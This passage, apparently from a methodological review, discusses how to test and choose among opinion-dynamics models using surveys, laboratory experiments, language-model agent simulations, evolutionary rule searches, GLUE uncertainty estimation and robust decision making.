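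The survey also interviews different people each time. Moor-Smith and Carpentras assume that the samples are large enough that this matters little. With 1,500 respondents and a broad spread of answers, chance would put two successive rounds about 0.01 apart even if nobody had changed their mind. That is a third of the average change they required, so sampling error cannot explain most of the movement, but it makes small improvements over the null model hard to detect. Treating an opinion as a single number on a survey scale may cause further distortion.

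Moor-Smith and Carpentras also warn against generalizing from four models to the whole field, and the test uses only six cases. Carpentras's 2025 outline of the project included six models, four of them simple, but the published test covers only two of the simple ones. None of the four tested models is a pure argument-exchange model, so the results provide no evidence about that rival.

In at least one related field, a simulation has beaten the no-change prediction. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) uses a language model to simulate how households judge the economy. The researchers registered their plan in advance, surveyed 1,999 Americans and predicted from the first answers alone how each person's confidence would change over eight weeks. Among the 1,034 who completed all three surveys, the simulation's errors were smaller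 than those of the no-change prediction. But after adjustment for people's initial confidence, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was only 0.089, so the predictions accounted for less than 1% of the remaining variation.

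## Can experiments identify the mechanism?

In an experiment, researchers can decide whose opinion a person hears and measure how far that person's own opinion moves. Rival models often predict different responses to a single opinion even when they predict the same histogram. Suppose someone at 2 on the European unification scale hears from someone at 3 and, on another occasion, from someone at 8.

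- Under plain averaging, the person moves up both times, and further the second time.
- Under bounded confidence with a bound of 2, the person moves only the first time.
- Under repulsion, the person moves up the first time and down the second.
- Under argument exchange, the person may also move after talking to someone else at 2, which none of the other three rules allows.

Assigning partners also rules out similarity as the reason people were paired. Friends may agree because they influence each other or because similar people become friends, and a record of their opinions mixes the two effects. Forcing the first vote similarly lets an experimenter distinguish Pólya's urn from local bias, which no record of free votes can do.

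### Disagreement and dislike

Takács, Flache and Mäs tested repulsion in two laboratory experiments at the University of Groningen, reported in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (2016). In the first, 89 sociology students rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. They then saw one other person's opinion on one of the issues, knowing nothing else about that person, and rated the issue again. Each student did this seven to nine times with different people and issues, which gave 617 observations.

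On average, the further apart two people were, the further the student moved towards the other person. The fitted curve was

move towards the other person = −4.35 + 0.34 × gap − 0.0009 × gap².

The students moved about 2 points closer at a gap of 20 and 17 points closer at a gap of 80. The squared term was too small to distinguish from zero, so the relationship was close to a straight line, as averaging predicts. Repulsion would have pushed the curve below zero at large gaps. In Jager and Amblard's run with two extreme camps, rejection began at the equivalent of 30 points, but the students moved about 5 points closer at that gap.

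The curve is below zero only when the gap is less than about 13 points. This may reflect a wish to be different, but random changes would also produce it, because if two people agree exactly, any change counts as a move away.

Random error can also make attraction look stronger than it is. Someone whose real view is 50 may carelessly answer 60 the first time and 50 the second, and seem to have moved towards a person at 20. Large measured gaps contain more of these errors. If errors account for a tenth of the variation in the gaps, they produce a slope of about 0.1 even without any influence. Neither experiment had a control group that answered twice without seeing anyone else's opinion, so random error could have hidden weak repulsion, though probably not strong repulsion.

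The second experiment tested whether people move away from the opinion of someone they dislike. It paired 100 students with partners in the same laboratory for a total of 850 interactions. In one condition, students saw only their partner's opinion. In the other, they also learned whether the partner studied a different subject, had sent them an insulting message or had betrayed them in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. After seeing the partner's opinion, 8.7% of participants in the disliking condition moved away from it, compared with 7.4% in the other condition, but this difference could easily be due to chance. In both conditions, about a third moved closer to the partner's opinion.

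This is better evidence about disagreement than about dislike, because the manipulation produced very little dislike. On a scale where 50 is neutral, average liking was 57 in the disliking condition and 60 in the other condition. However, participants tended to dislike partners who disagreed with them strongly, and they still moved towards those partners' opinions.

Bounded confidence did no better than repulsion. If people ignore opinions far from their own, they should be most likely to keep their opinion unchanged when the gap is large. In the second experiment, however, 75% of opinions did not change among the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps, compared with about 51% at both medium and large gaps.

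Takács and colleagues point out that the participants were anonymous students who probably assumed their partners were students too. The experiments also deliberately left out group membership, which some theories treat as the cause of repulsion.

### Political posts on Facebook

Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, looked for repulsion where it seemed more likely. They combined several rival rules in one equation, so that the data could choose between them. With opinions from 0 to 1,

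move towards the source = α × (1 − γ × gap) × gap.

Here α is how persuasive the message is, and γ is how quickly influence weakens with distance. If γ = 0, the equation describes averaging. If γ is between 0 and 1, people close a smaller fraction of a large gap than of a small one, but never move away. If γ is above 1, they move away whenever the gap is larger than 1/γ.

In the first of two studies, 199 Dutch Facebook users with an interest in politics read posts for or against development aid and tax deals with multinationals. The researchers kept 311 responses after excluding careless respondents. They estimated that repulsion begins when two opinions differ by about 80% of the scale. Someone at 2 on the unification scale who hears from someone at 8 would move up by about 0.3 points. Someone at 0 who hears from someone at 10 would move away by about 0.5 points if the scale extended below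 0.

Respondents at the end of the scale cannot report a more extreme opinion, so the scale can hide repulsion where it should be strongest. Nearly a fifth of the answers were at one end before anyone read a post. Keijzer and colleagues therefore treated an end-of-scale answer given after reading as "at least this extreme", which let their statistical model estimate movement beyond the scale. They did not make the same correction for the answers given beforehand or for readers' estimates of the post author's position.

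Even so, the evidence for repulsion was weak. Plain averaging, which has one fewer parameter, fitted the responses equally well. In the second study, 272 people read posts written by earlier participants, and their opinions changed no more than when they read nothing. Most of the opinion change in that study could therefore have been measurement error.

The wording of the posts had a clearer effect. Some posts appealed to harm and fairness, which tend to matter most to people on the left, and others to loyalty, authority and purity, which matter more to people on the right. According to the fitted model, very right-wing readers moved away from posts that appealed to harm and fairness, however small the disagreement was. Among the 62 people who answered again a week later, the effect of wording had largely disappeared, though this group was small. If the immediate effect is real, a model in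 which repulsion depends only on the size of the disagreement leaves out something important.

Other researchers have found stronger signs of repulsion. As Keijzer and colleagues recount, Bail and colleagues (2018) showed people tweets from supporters of the opposing party over a longer period, and their opinions moved further away. Liu and Srivastava (2015) found that strongly dissimilar US senators could also move apart after contact. Studies seem to find repulsion fairly regularly on issues where people identify strongly with a party, but not on less charged issues. The Groningen results may therefore hold for anonymous students but not for committed partisans. The Senate evidence is harder to interpret because senators also respond to their parties and voters.

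In *Interventions for softening can lead to hardening of opinions*, Spitz, Abu-Akel and West (2021) tried to soften people's views in an experiment that attributed opinions to different celebrities and experts. Instead, participants' views hardened when an expert disagreed with them, which looks like repulsion. But their views also hardened when a disliked celebrity agreed with them. If people moved away from sources they disliked, that agreement should have softened their views. Identifying repulsion therefore requires knowing who expressed which opinion, not only that views hardened.

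### Hearing both sides

Mäs and Flache showed in laboratory groups that people can become more extreme when like-minded partners give them new arguments. In *Measuring processing biases in balanced argument experiments*, Banisch and Shamon (2023) measured attitudes to six ways of generating electricity before and after people saw a balanced set of arguments for and against. They then estimated the strength of biased assimilation, which they call biased processing.

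The strength of the bias can determine whether an opinion becomes more moderate or more extreme. Suppose someone remembers five arguments about wind power, four of them in favour, and then reads equal numbers for and against. Each argument the person accepts replaces a randomly chosen old one. If the person accepts favourable arguments twice as often as unfavourable ones, two thirds of the accepted arguments are in favour. That is less than the four fifths the person started with, so the opinion moves towards the middle. If the person accepts favourable arguments nine times as often, nine tenths of the accepted arguments are in favour, and the opinion becomes more extreme.

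Banisch and Shamon found that the bias was weak enough to moderate attitudes to gas and biomass, but strong enough to polarize attitudes to coal, solar power, and onshore and offshore wind power. A balanced public debate might therefore bring people together on gas and drive them apart on wind, even if the same mechanism is at work in both. To predict a debate's effect, a government would need to know both the mechanism and the strength of the bias on that issue.

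In *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, the two researchers also estimated the strength of biased processing twice, once from how individuals responded to arguments and once from the distribution of attitudes in the survey. The estimates were highly compatible. This supports biased processing more strongly than a good fit to the distribution alone, because the bias needed to reproduce the distribution could have clearly differed from the bias individuals showed. But both estimates came from the same survey experiment, and their agreement does not rule out a repulsion model that would pass the same test.

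### From one response to a whole population

A measured response is more useful when researchers use it to predict something they have not yet observed. In *An empirical study on micro influence and macro dynamics of opinion formation*, Mäs describes an online experiment in which people's opinions moved linearly towards the average of the opinions they saw. The researchers used this rule to predict how whole groups would change, then tested the prediction with data from another experiment. Opinions became less polarized when people could influence each other, and large-scale field data were consistent with this.

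Keijzer and colleagues put their own estimates into a simulation of 50 people on social media. They let each person hear only from the people with the most similar opinions, a "filter bubble", and varied the size of that bubble. Across 10,000 runs, opinions became less polarized as the bubbles grew, so contact with more distant opinions reduced polarization on balance.

That result depends on where opinions start. The simulated opinions began evenly spread across the scale, so only about 4% of random pairs were more than 80% of the scale apart. If half the population had started at each end, about half of all random pairs would have been that far apart, and neither camp would have moved under the average estimates. The same measured response therefore predicts that citizens' meetings would help camps at 2 and 8 but do nothing for camps at 0 and 10.

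Experiments can also supply the rules for a new model. *Deriving An Opinion Dynamics Model From Experimental Data* used an experiment in which participants said whether they agreed or disagreed and how strongly, from 1 to 10. Those with extreme opinions changed them much less than those with neutral ones. The resulting model could polarize an unpolarized population and could also maintain a wide variety of opinions. But it was one of the four models that failed to beat the no-change prediction on European surveys. Rules that describe a single exchange well may explain too little of how a country's opinions change over two years.

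Experiments can also fail to distinguish between rival explanations. Modellers often explain why discussion makes groups more extreme by assuming that extremists are harder to persuade. Gabbay (2019) reproduced the results of an experiment on three-person online discussions with a model that lacks that assumption. How far a group moves is macro-level data even when the group is very small, so researchers also need to measure how each member responds.

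In a study of 861 people, *Modeling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behavior*, Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2016) tested an averaging model in which each person had their own susceptibility to influence. They tested it on data they had not used to calibrate it. They also ran a separate control experiment to measure how much people's revisions varied unpredictably, which limits how well any model can predict individual responses. They attributed more than two thirds of the prediction errors to this variation and not to faults in the model. Without such a control, researchers may reject a good rule because people are inconsistent.

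### What a laboratory result leaves open

Even well-designed experiments face difficulties. First, the models' concepts are vague. A simulated "meeting" could correspond to reading a post, chatting for ten minutes or knowing a colleague for years, and experimenters have to pick one. Second, experimenters cannot set some parameters directly. For example, they cannot instruct a participant to have a confidence bound of 2. Adams, White and Araujo (2022) designed an experiment around a different theory of opinion exchange, the Martins model, because its parameter is easier to control.

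An experiment may show that people close a fifth of the gap after one exposure, but modelers also need to know how many such exposures people have in a year. Researchers can at best estimate the two in combination from surveys, so an experiment that measures one could in principle help them work out the other. This works only if each exposure has the same effect, and the evidence is against that. Takács and colleagues found that people moved much less after a second message than after the first, while in the first Facebook study the effect of a post seemed, if anything, larger a week later.

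Outside the laboratory, several processes also operate at once. On the same day, a person may shift towards a friend's view, away from a politician's and in response to the news. An experiment that isolates one process can show that it exists without showing how much it contributes. The strength of a process may also depend on the setting, as the differences between gas and wind power and between students and partisans suggest. A negative result in one setting is therefore stronger evidence against a universal law of repulsion than against repulsion in other settings.

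Researchers can't observe opinions directly, and the answers people give may distort them. Suppose real opinions run from 0 to 1, but people report ten times the square of their opinion. Two people with opinions of 0.4 and 0.8 report 1.6 and 6.4, an average of 4. They meet and both move to 0.6, as the Deffuant model predicts with μ = 1/2. Both now report 3.6, so the average answer has fallen even though the average opinion has not changed. A researcher who took the answers at face value would wrongly reject the Deffuant model, because in that model the average never changes.

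The same distortion affects the confidence bound. A real gap of 0.2 appears as 0.8 points between opinions of 0.1 and 0.3, but as 3.2 points between opinions of 0.7 and 0.9. People with one fixed bound would therefore seem more open-minded at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Random assignment controls what people hear but not how they turn their opinions into numbers, so it does not help.

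### Simulations with language-model agents

Some researchers now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as the agents in a simulation. Each agent gets a written profile and a description of its situation, and the model generates what the agent says and does. Researchers can rerun the same conversation with one thing changed, which they can't do with real people.

When a simulation's agents run on a language model, a familiar pattern has even more possible causes than usual. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, imagine a simulated social network on which agents become polarized. The cause could be the agents' instructions, the network, the algorithm that ranks posts or some combination of these. The language model may also have learned about human behaviour from its training text, but it is hard to check whether it is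 using the relevant part of what it learned.

Many researchers have nevertheless relied on whether the agents seem human. According to Zhao and colleagues, a 2025 review by Larooij and Törnberg found that 22 of 35 studies used "believability" as their main test, judged by people or language models. The review also criticized studies for ignoring established work on validating simulations. Believable agents may be good enough for trying out ideas. In one project, a university's emergency planners noticed mistakes in a simulation and were reminded of practical concerns such as wheelchair ramps. But the believability of agents is not evidence that a ranking algorithm splits real populations.

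Zhao and colleagues propose four levels to make clear what a simulation can support:

- At level 0, there is a working simulation but no defined pattern to explain.
- At level 1, researchers define a pattern and the simulation produces it.
- At level 2, they also state which parts of the simulation represent which causes in the world.
- At level 3, they provide evidence that bears on those claims and could show them to be wrong.

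The scale is useful for spotting simulations that researchers have tested only at level 1 but use to predict the effects of a new policy. It is less useful for choosing between rival models, because a repulsion model and an argument-exchange model could both reach level 3. The paper acknowledges that level 3 does not yet distinguish between strong and weak evidence.

### Adding one rule at a time

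*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* describes RePair, a method for running controlled experiments in these simulations. Researchers build a simulated world and run it with and without one additional sentence in every agent's profile that describes a behavioural rule. They keep the language model, background text and starting conditions the same in both runs, then compare the outcomes. They record in advance which way they expect each rule to change the outcome, and they repeat the comparison with several language models and wordings.

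The experiments tested 23 rules in four simulated worlds, which covered segregation, contributions to a shared fund, group discussion and the spread of cooperation. For 12 rules, the 90% interval for the effect lay entirely in the predicted direction. If none of the rules had an effect, we would expect only about one such result by chance. Adding a rule in words can therefore measurably change a simulated population.

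Records of what agents did can separate rules that the overall outcome barely distinguishes. In the segregation world, the outcome was the difference between the rates at which white and Black households left a neighbourhood, which was 2.4 percentage points per half-year without any added rule. A preference for neighbours of one's own group raised it to 4.9, and an expectation that similar neighbours would soon leave raised it to 4.5. But the preference mostly made white households leave, while the expectation made both groups leave more often and much earlier.

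These records can also show that a real effect has been wrongly explained. In the world designed to study the spread of cooperation, 16 agents played in groups of four and changed groups after every round. Each agent had 20 credits per round and chose how many to put into a shared fund. One rule told agents that they tended to do what the people around them had been doing. It raised the average contribution from 5.9 to 7.7 credits, but contributions were already higher in the first round (7.3 credits compared with 5.7), before any agent had seen what others gave. Contagion, the apparent explanation, could not have caused that early difference. The rule itself seems to have made the agents more generous. Cooperation may still have spread later, but testing this would require changing what agents could see of each other's contributions.

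Group discussion produced another mismatch. Four agents started at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to 3 and talked until they agreed. Group polarization would have moved them towards 3, but without an added rule they moved slightly towards the middle, by 0.09 points on average. A rule that encouraged them to say what they really thought raised the number of speaking turns from 2.5 to 6.2 without clearly making their opinions more extreme. A rule that made new arguments more persuasive moved opinions by 0.19 points in the expected direction, but this could have been chance. These results are not evidence against argument exchange in people, because the agents may just be inclined to compromise.

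Small changes in wording can affect agents' behavior as much as the rule itself. The researchers wrote 26 versions of a sentence about disliking unequal outcomes, and half of them shifted the contribution rate in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Moving a sentence about matching others' contributions from the end of the profile to near the beginning removed about two thirds of its effect. A researcher who tried only one sentence could easily mistake an effect of its wording for a social mechanism.

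The researchers limit their causal claims to the simulated worlds and the versions they tested. They suggest using the method to screen explanations before testing them on people, and they do not claim that the agents behave like their human counterparts.

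## What should be done when several models survive?

If several models pass every test, researchers can still work out what the models agree on, what to measure next and which decisions are safe under all of them. If only one passes, that may be because nobody has looked for others. Researchers should search for alternatives before relying on it, though even a thorough search can miss mechanisms that nobody has thought of.

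### Searching for rivals

When there are few possible rules, researchers can try them all. Vieira and Goles (2020) did this in *Dynamics of extended Schelling models* for agents of two types on a grid. Each agent has four nearest neighbours, so it can have zero to four neighbours of its own type. A rule specifies whether the agent is satisfied in each of these five cases, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible rules. Only a few rules turned a random arrangement into a fully or nearly fully segregated one, and many never settled down. Someone who observes near-total segregation can therefore list every rule of this kind that fits, though rules of other kinds might fit too.

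Most families of rules are far too large for this. Inverse generative social science, Epstein's programme for finding rules automatically, uses an evolutionary algorithm instead. *Inverse Generative Social Science* sets out what the modeller has to do:

1. Choose the pattern to reproduce.
2. Supply building blocks for rules, such as the share of neighbours of one's own race.
3. State how the blocks may be combined, for example by division or by "if-then".
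4. Choose a measure of fit.
5. Choose an algorithm that simulates each candidate rule, discards those that fit badly, and alters or combines the others to make new ones.
6. Decide when to stop, for example after a set number of generations.

Gunaratne, Hatna and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Mixed Patterns of Residential Segregation*, used this method to study the coexistence of segregated and integrated neighbourhoods, which Schelling's model cannot produce. They supplied six building blocks, including race, distance from the current home and the household's past tendency to move. Rules could multiply and divide these, so the number of possible formulas is unlimited unless the modeller caps their length.

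The best rule scored 0.305 on a measure with a maximum of 0.333. It rates a neighbourhood as

attractiveness = −(tendency to move)/(share of neighbours of one's own race).

With a tendency to move of 0.5, raising the share of similar neighbours from 10% to 20% improves the rating from −5 to −2.5, but raising it from 80% to 90% improves the rating only from −0.63 to −0.56. Households care a lot about having a few similar neighbours and very little about having more. The runner-up, a much longer formula, scored 0.226, and Schelling's own rule scored 0.061. This search found one clear winner, but the target was an artificial pattern. Gunaratne and colleagues add that a preference for less isolated neighbourhoods, or for neighbours who have lived there longer, may produce weaker mixed patterns. More rules might survive in a city with a weaker mix.

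In *Examining inverse generative social science to study targets of interest*, Chesney, Jaffer and Pasley (2024) list the ability to fit complex non-linear models as one of the great advantages of inverse generative social science. That flexibility also makes a good fit weaker evidence for any particular model.

### Counting the rivals

Two evolved rules can look different but express the same mechanism. Greig and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Logic for Agent-Based Models from Domain Independent Primitives*, tried to rediscover a version of the Deffuant model with a confidence bound of 0.2. They supplied only 13 general operators, such as addition, squaring and "less than", and allowed programs of up to 20 instructions. A full-length program therefore has 13²⁰, or about 2 × 10²², possible sequences of operators, not counting the choice of inputs for each operator.

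Three of ten repeat searches got stuck. The successful ones produced programs with differently written logic. One divides 1 by the gap between two opinions, squares the result and checks whether it exceeds about 24.99. This is almost the same rule as bounded confidence, though it looks very different, because 1/gap² is above 25 exactly when the gap is below 0.2. A modeller who counted programs would have overestimated the number of rival mechanisms.

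The search also had unusually good data, with both people's opinions recorded before and after every meeting. If the rules had only had to match a histogram, more genuinely different ones would probably have survived.

The number of survivors also depends on how strict the test is. *Structural Sculpting* (Schubotz, Chappin and Scholz, 2025) used an algorithm to reorder or leave out procedures in a model of how Dutch households adopt solar panels. More than 10²⁰ versions were possible. Of 20,000 runs, 444 produced an adoption curve that changed over time, and almost 60% of those passed the test for all 12 provinces. One of the successful versions had no random encounters between households.

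However, the test only removed runs with exceptionally large errors, and the measure of fit could align the curves by stretching or compressing time. Schubotz and colleagues ran each version only twice and did not calibrate its parameters. Some versions produced a changing curve in one run and a flat line in the other. The large number of survivors is therefore better evidence that the test was lenient than that there are hundreds of serious explanations for solar adoption.

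Knowledge about people can shorten the list of surviving models. After a similar search found many alternative rules for how people drink alcohol, *Exploring social theory integration in agent-based modelling using multi-objective grammatical evolution* recommended asking experts in the field which were credible.

### Keeping several causal models

In *Causal ABMs*, Valogianni and Padmanabhan propose aiming for a set of plausible causal models from the start. They simulated 23 people who decided each day whether to share political news. Six rules influenced the decision. For example, people might share a story because enough similar friends had done so, because an influential contact had, or because it had gone viral. The researchers then treated the form of the rules as known and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the seven parameter values.

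The three best solutions matched the data about as well as the true values did:

| | True values | Solution 1 | Solution 2 | Solution 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of similar friends needed | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Chance of following an influential contact | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance of sharing a viral story | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Chance of sharing after a rare event | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
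| Error (lower is better) | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |

The solutions differ on rare events, which is a sign that the data contain little information about those events. But in all three, the chance of sharing a viral story is below 0.3, when the true value was 0.9. A user who trusted this agreement would wrongly conclude that viral stories hardly matter. The solutions may agree partly because the algorithm makes new candidates out of old ones, so its best solutions are often derived from the same earlier candidates.

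Valogianni and Padmanabhan report that their solutions were much closer to the true values than the best of 735 random guesses. That result depends almost entirely on one parameter, the number of friends who must share a story before a person follows. Its true value required more than 22 friends, which is impossible in a group of 23, so the rule never operated. Without that parameter, the three best random guesses were on average closer to the true values than the solutions were (a distance of 0.65 compared with 1.00), even though they fitted worse.

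Collecting several solutions is still better than reporting only one. But the set should come from many separate searches, and researchers should test on simulated data whether it usually contains a solution close to the true one.

### Predicting with every acceptable model

Hydrologists have a standard way to make predictions from a set of surviving models, called generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE), which Keith Beven and Andrew Binley introduced in 1992. It can be applied to pairs of people in the Deffuant model, where the average gap between their opinions after t years is exp(−2μrt) times the starting gap, μ is the convergence rate and r is the number of meetings a year. Suppose a study finds that the average gap after one year is about 14% of its starting size.

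1. Draw thousands of combinations of μ and r from plausible ranges, such as 0 to 0.5 for μ and 0 to 20 for r.
2. Run the model with each combination and score how well it matches the 14%.
3. Reject every combination that scores below a threshold. Here, that could mean any with an average gap outside 10 to 18%.
4. Weight the remaining combinations by their scores, so that the weights add up to 1.
5. Make a prediction with each one and report the spread, often as the range that contains the middle 90% of the weight.

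The surviving models can be useful for predicting the effect of one change and nearly useless for another. If people met twice as often, the models would all predict that between 1 and 3.2% of the gap remains after a year. If a government arranged one extra meeting for each pair at the end of the year, the predictions would range from 0 to about 16%, because a single meeting closes the whole gap at μ = 0.5 but only a tenth of it at μ = 0.05.

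Researchers can include rival mechanisms by drawing both a model and its parameters in the first step. The procedure then resembles approximate Bayesian computation, except that the scores and weights don't have to come from probability theory.

Statisticians object to this freedom. In 2006, Pietro Mantovan and Ezio Todini argued that GLUE with informal scores is incoherent because it does not make proper use of additional data. Suppose two parameter settings score 0.8 and 0.7, however long the record is. Their weights are 0.53 and 0.47 after one year and the same after a hundred. With a proper likelihood, evidence accumulates. If each year's data are 1.1 times as probable under one setting as under the other, a hundred independent years of data are about 14,000 times as probable.

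The modeller also chooses the threshold. If the modeller in the example accepted gaps of 5 to 25%, the prediction for twice as many meetings would widen from 1–3.2% to about 0.3–6.3%. A "90% range" from GLUE therefore won't necessarily contain the truth 90% of the time.

Beven and colleagues replied in 2008 that a formal likelihood is only as reliable as its assumptions about errors. If a rain gauge reads too low every year, a hundred years of records all contain the same error. A likelihood that treats the errors as independent will then put nearly all its weight on one parameter setting, which may fit best only because it compensates for the faulty gauge. Beven had also proposed that modellers set the limits of acceptable error before they run the model, based on how accurate the measurements are.

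This is a good reason to keep a wide set of surviving models when nobody understands the errors, as is usual with opinion surveys, but it does not turn the weights into probabilities. Opinion modellers who use GLUE should report the range as the spread of their acceptable models' predictions, and show how it changes with the acceptance threshold.

### When agreement is evidence

Checking whether different models lead to the same conclusion is called robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins made the case for it in 1966 with the phrase "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Every model contains false assumptions, but if models with different false assumptions lead to the same conclusion, it probably does not depend on any of those assumptions.

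Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models guarantees a conclusion only if at least one of the models is true, which is usually unknown. This is correct, but agreement can still be evidence. Its strength depends on how independent the models are. Suppose each of three models would support a conclusion with probability 0.9 if the conclusion were true and 0.3 if it were false. If the models are independent, their agreement is 0.9³/0.3³ = 27 times as probable when the conclusion is true as when it is false. If all three just repeat the same assumption, the ratio is 3, the same as for one model.

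The Deffuant and Hegselmann-Krause models both predict that nobody's opinion will leave the range of the starting opinions. But both assume that people only move towards each other, so their agreement gives the prediction no support beyond that assumption. Models can also agree because of how researchers calibrated them. When Moor-Smith and Carpentras calibrated four models on European surveys, the models mostly ended up predicting no change, because the calibration search had settled on parameter values that kept opinions fixed.

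A useful check is to list what the surviving models have in common and build a model without it. In the news-sharing example, a researcher could fix the chance of sharing a viral story at 0.9 and search for the other parameters again. The true parameter values include this chance and fit as well as the best solution, so a thorough search would have shown that the survivors' agreement was misleading.

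### Choosing the next measurement

The surviving models can help researchers decide which data to collect next. A measurement is useful if the models predict different results for it and the difference is large compared with the measurement error.

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 that researchers compare experiments by how much they can expect each one to reduce their uncertainty. If n models are equally probable, the uncertainty is log₂ n bits. With bounded confidence, repulsion and argument exchange equally probable, it is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A government with two camps at 2 and 8 could consider three studies:

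- Another histogram that all three models predict equally well would provide 0 bits.
- Conversations between people with identical opinions would change opinions only under argument exchange. There is a one in three chance that this settles the matter and a two in three chance that two models remain, with 1 bit of uncertainty. The expected gain is 1.58 − 0.67, or about 0.92 bits.
- Conversations between the camps would leave opinions unchanged under bounded confidence, push them apart under repulsion and bring them closer under argument exchange. This could provide all 1.58 bits.

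These figures assume that researchers can read the result without error. If the models predict that the average gap between partners changes by −0.5, 0 or 0.5 points, and individual changes vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2, a study of 16 pairs has a standard error of 0.5, and researchers could easily pick the wrong model. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 0.1, and the three predictions are easy to tell apart.

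A decision-maker can sometimes rely on a less informative study, because only models that imply different decisions need to be told apart. Bounded confidence and repulsion both imply that the government should not pay for meetings between the camps, so it does not need to know which of those two is right. If only one of the three mechanisms is at work, the study of conversations between like-minded people would settle the decision just as well, without the risk of hardening anyone's views against the other camp.

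### Choosing a policy that works under every survivor

When a decision cannot wait for another study, the government can compare its options under each surviving model. The table uses invented scores, and a positive score means that an option's benefits exceed its costs. The pilot holds meetings in a few towns, and the government expands it only if the camps move closer together there than they do in similar towns without meetings.

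| Option | Bounded confidence | Repulsion | Argument exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| No meetings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meetings nationwide | −2 | −6 | 8 |
| Pilot first | −1 | −1 | 6 |

A government that wants the best worst case would hold no meetings, since every other option could lead to a loss. But compared with the pilot, this gives up a possible gain of 6 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The government could instead minimise regret, which is the difference between an option's score and the best score available under the same model. The largest regret is 8 for no meetings, 6 for nationwide meetings and 2 for the pilot, so it would choose the pilot. It could also decide that it can accept a loss of 1 but not of 6, and choose the pilot because that option has the largest possible gain within the limit.

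If the government is willing to assign probabilities, rough ones are enough. When bounded confidence and repulsion are equally probable, the pilot has the highest average score if the probability of argument exchange is between about 14% and 60%. Researchers who disagree about whether that probability is 20% or 50% can still agree on the pilot. Above 60%, nationwide meetings have the highest average score, so it would matter a great deal whether an estimate that high was right.

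Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed this approach for long-term policy and called it robust decision making. They run each policy through many plausible models, look for the conditions under which it fails, and then try to change the policy so that it copes with them. Starting with a pilot is one such change, because a pilot would do less damage than nationwide meetings if the repulsion model is correct.

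A policy that is acceptable under every surviving model can still fail if all of those models are wrong. The pilot offers some protection against this too, because the decision to expand it depends on what happens in the towns rather than on which model the government believes.
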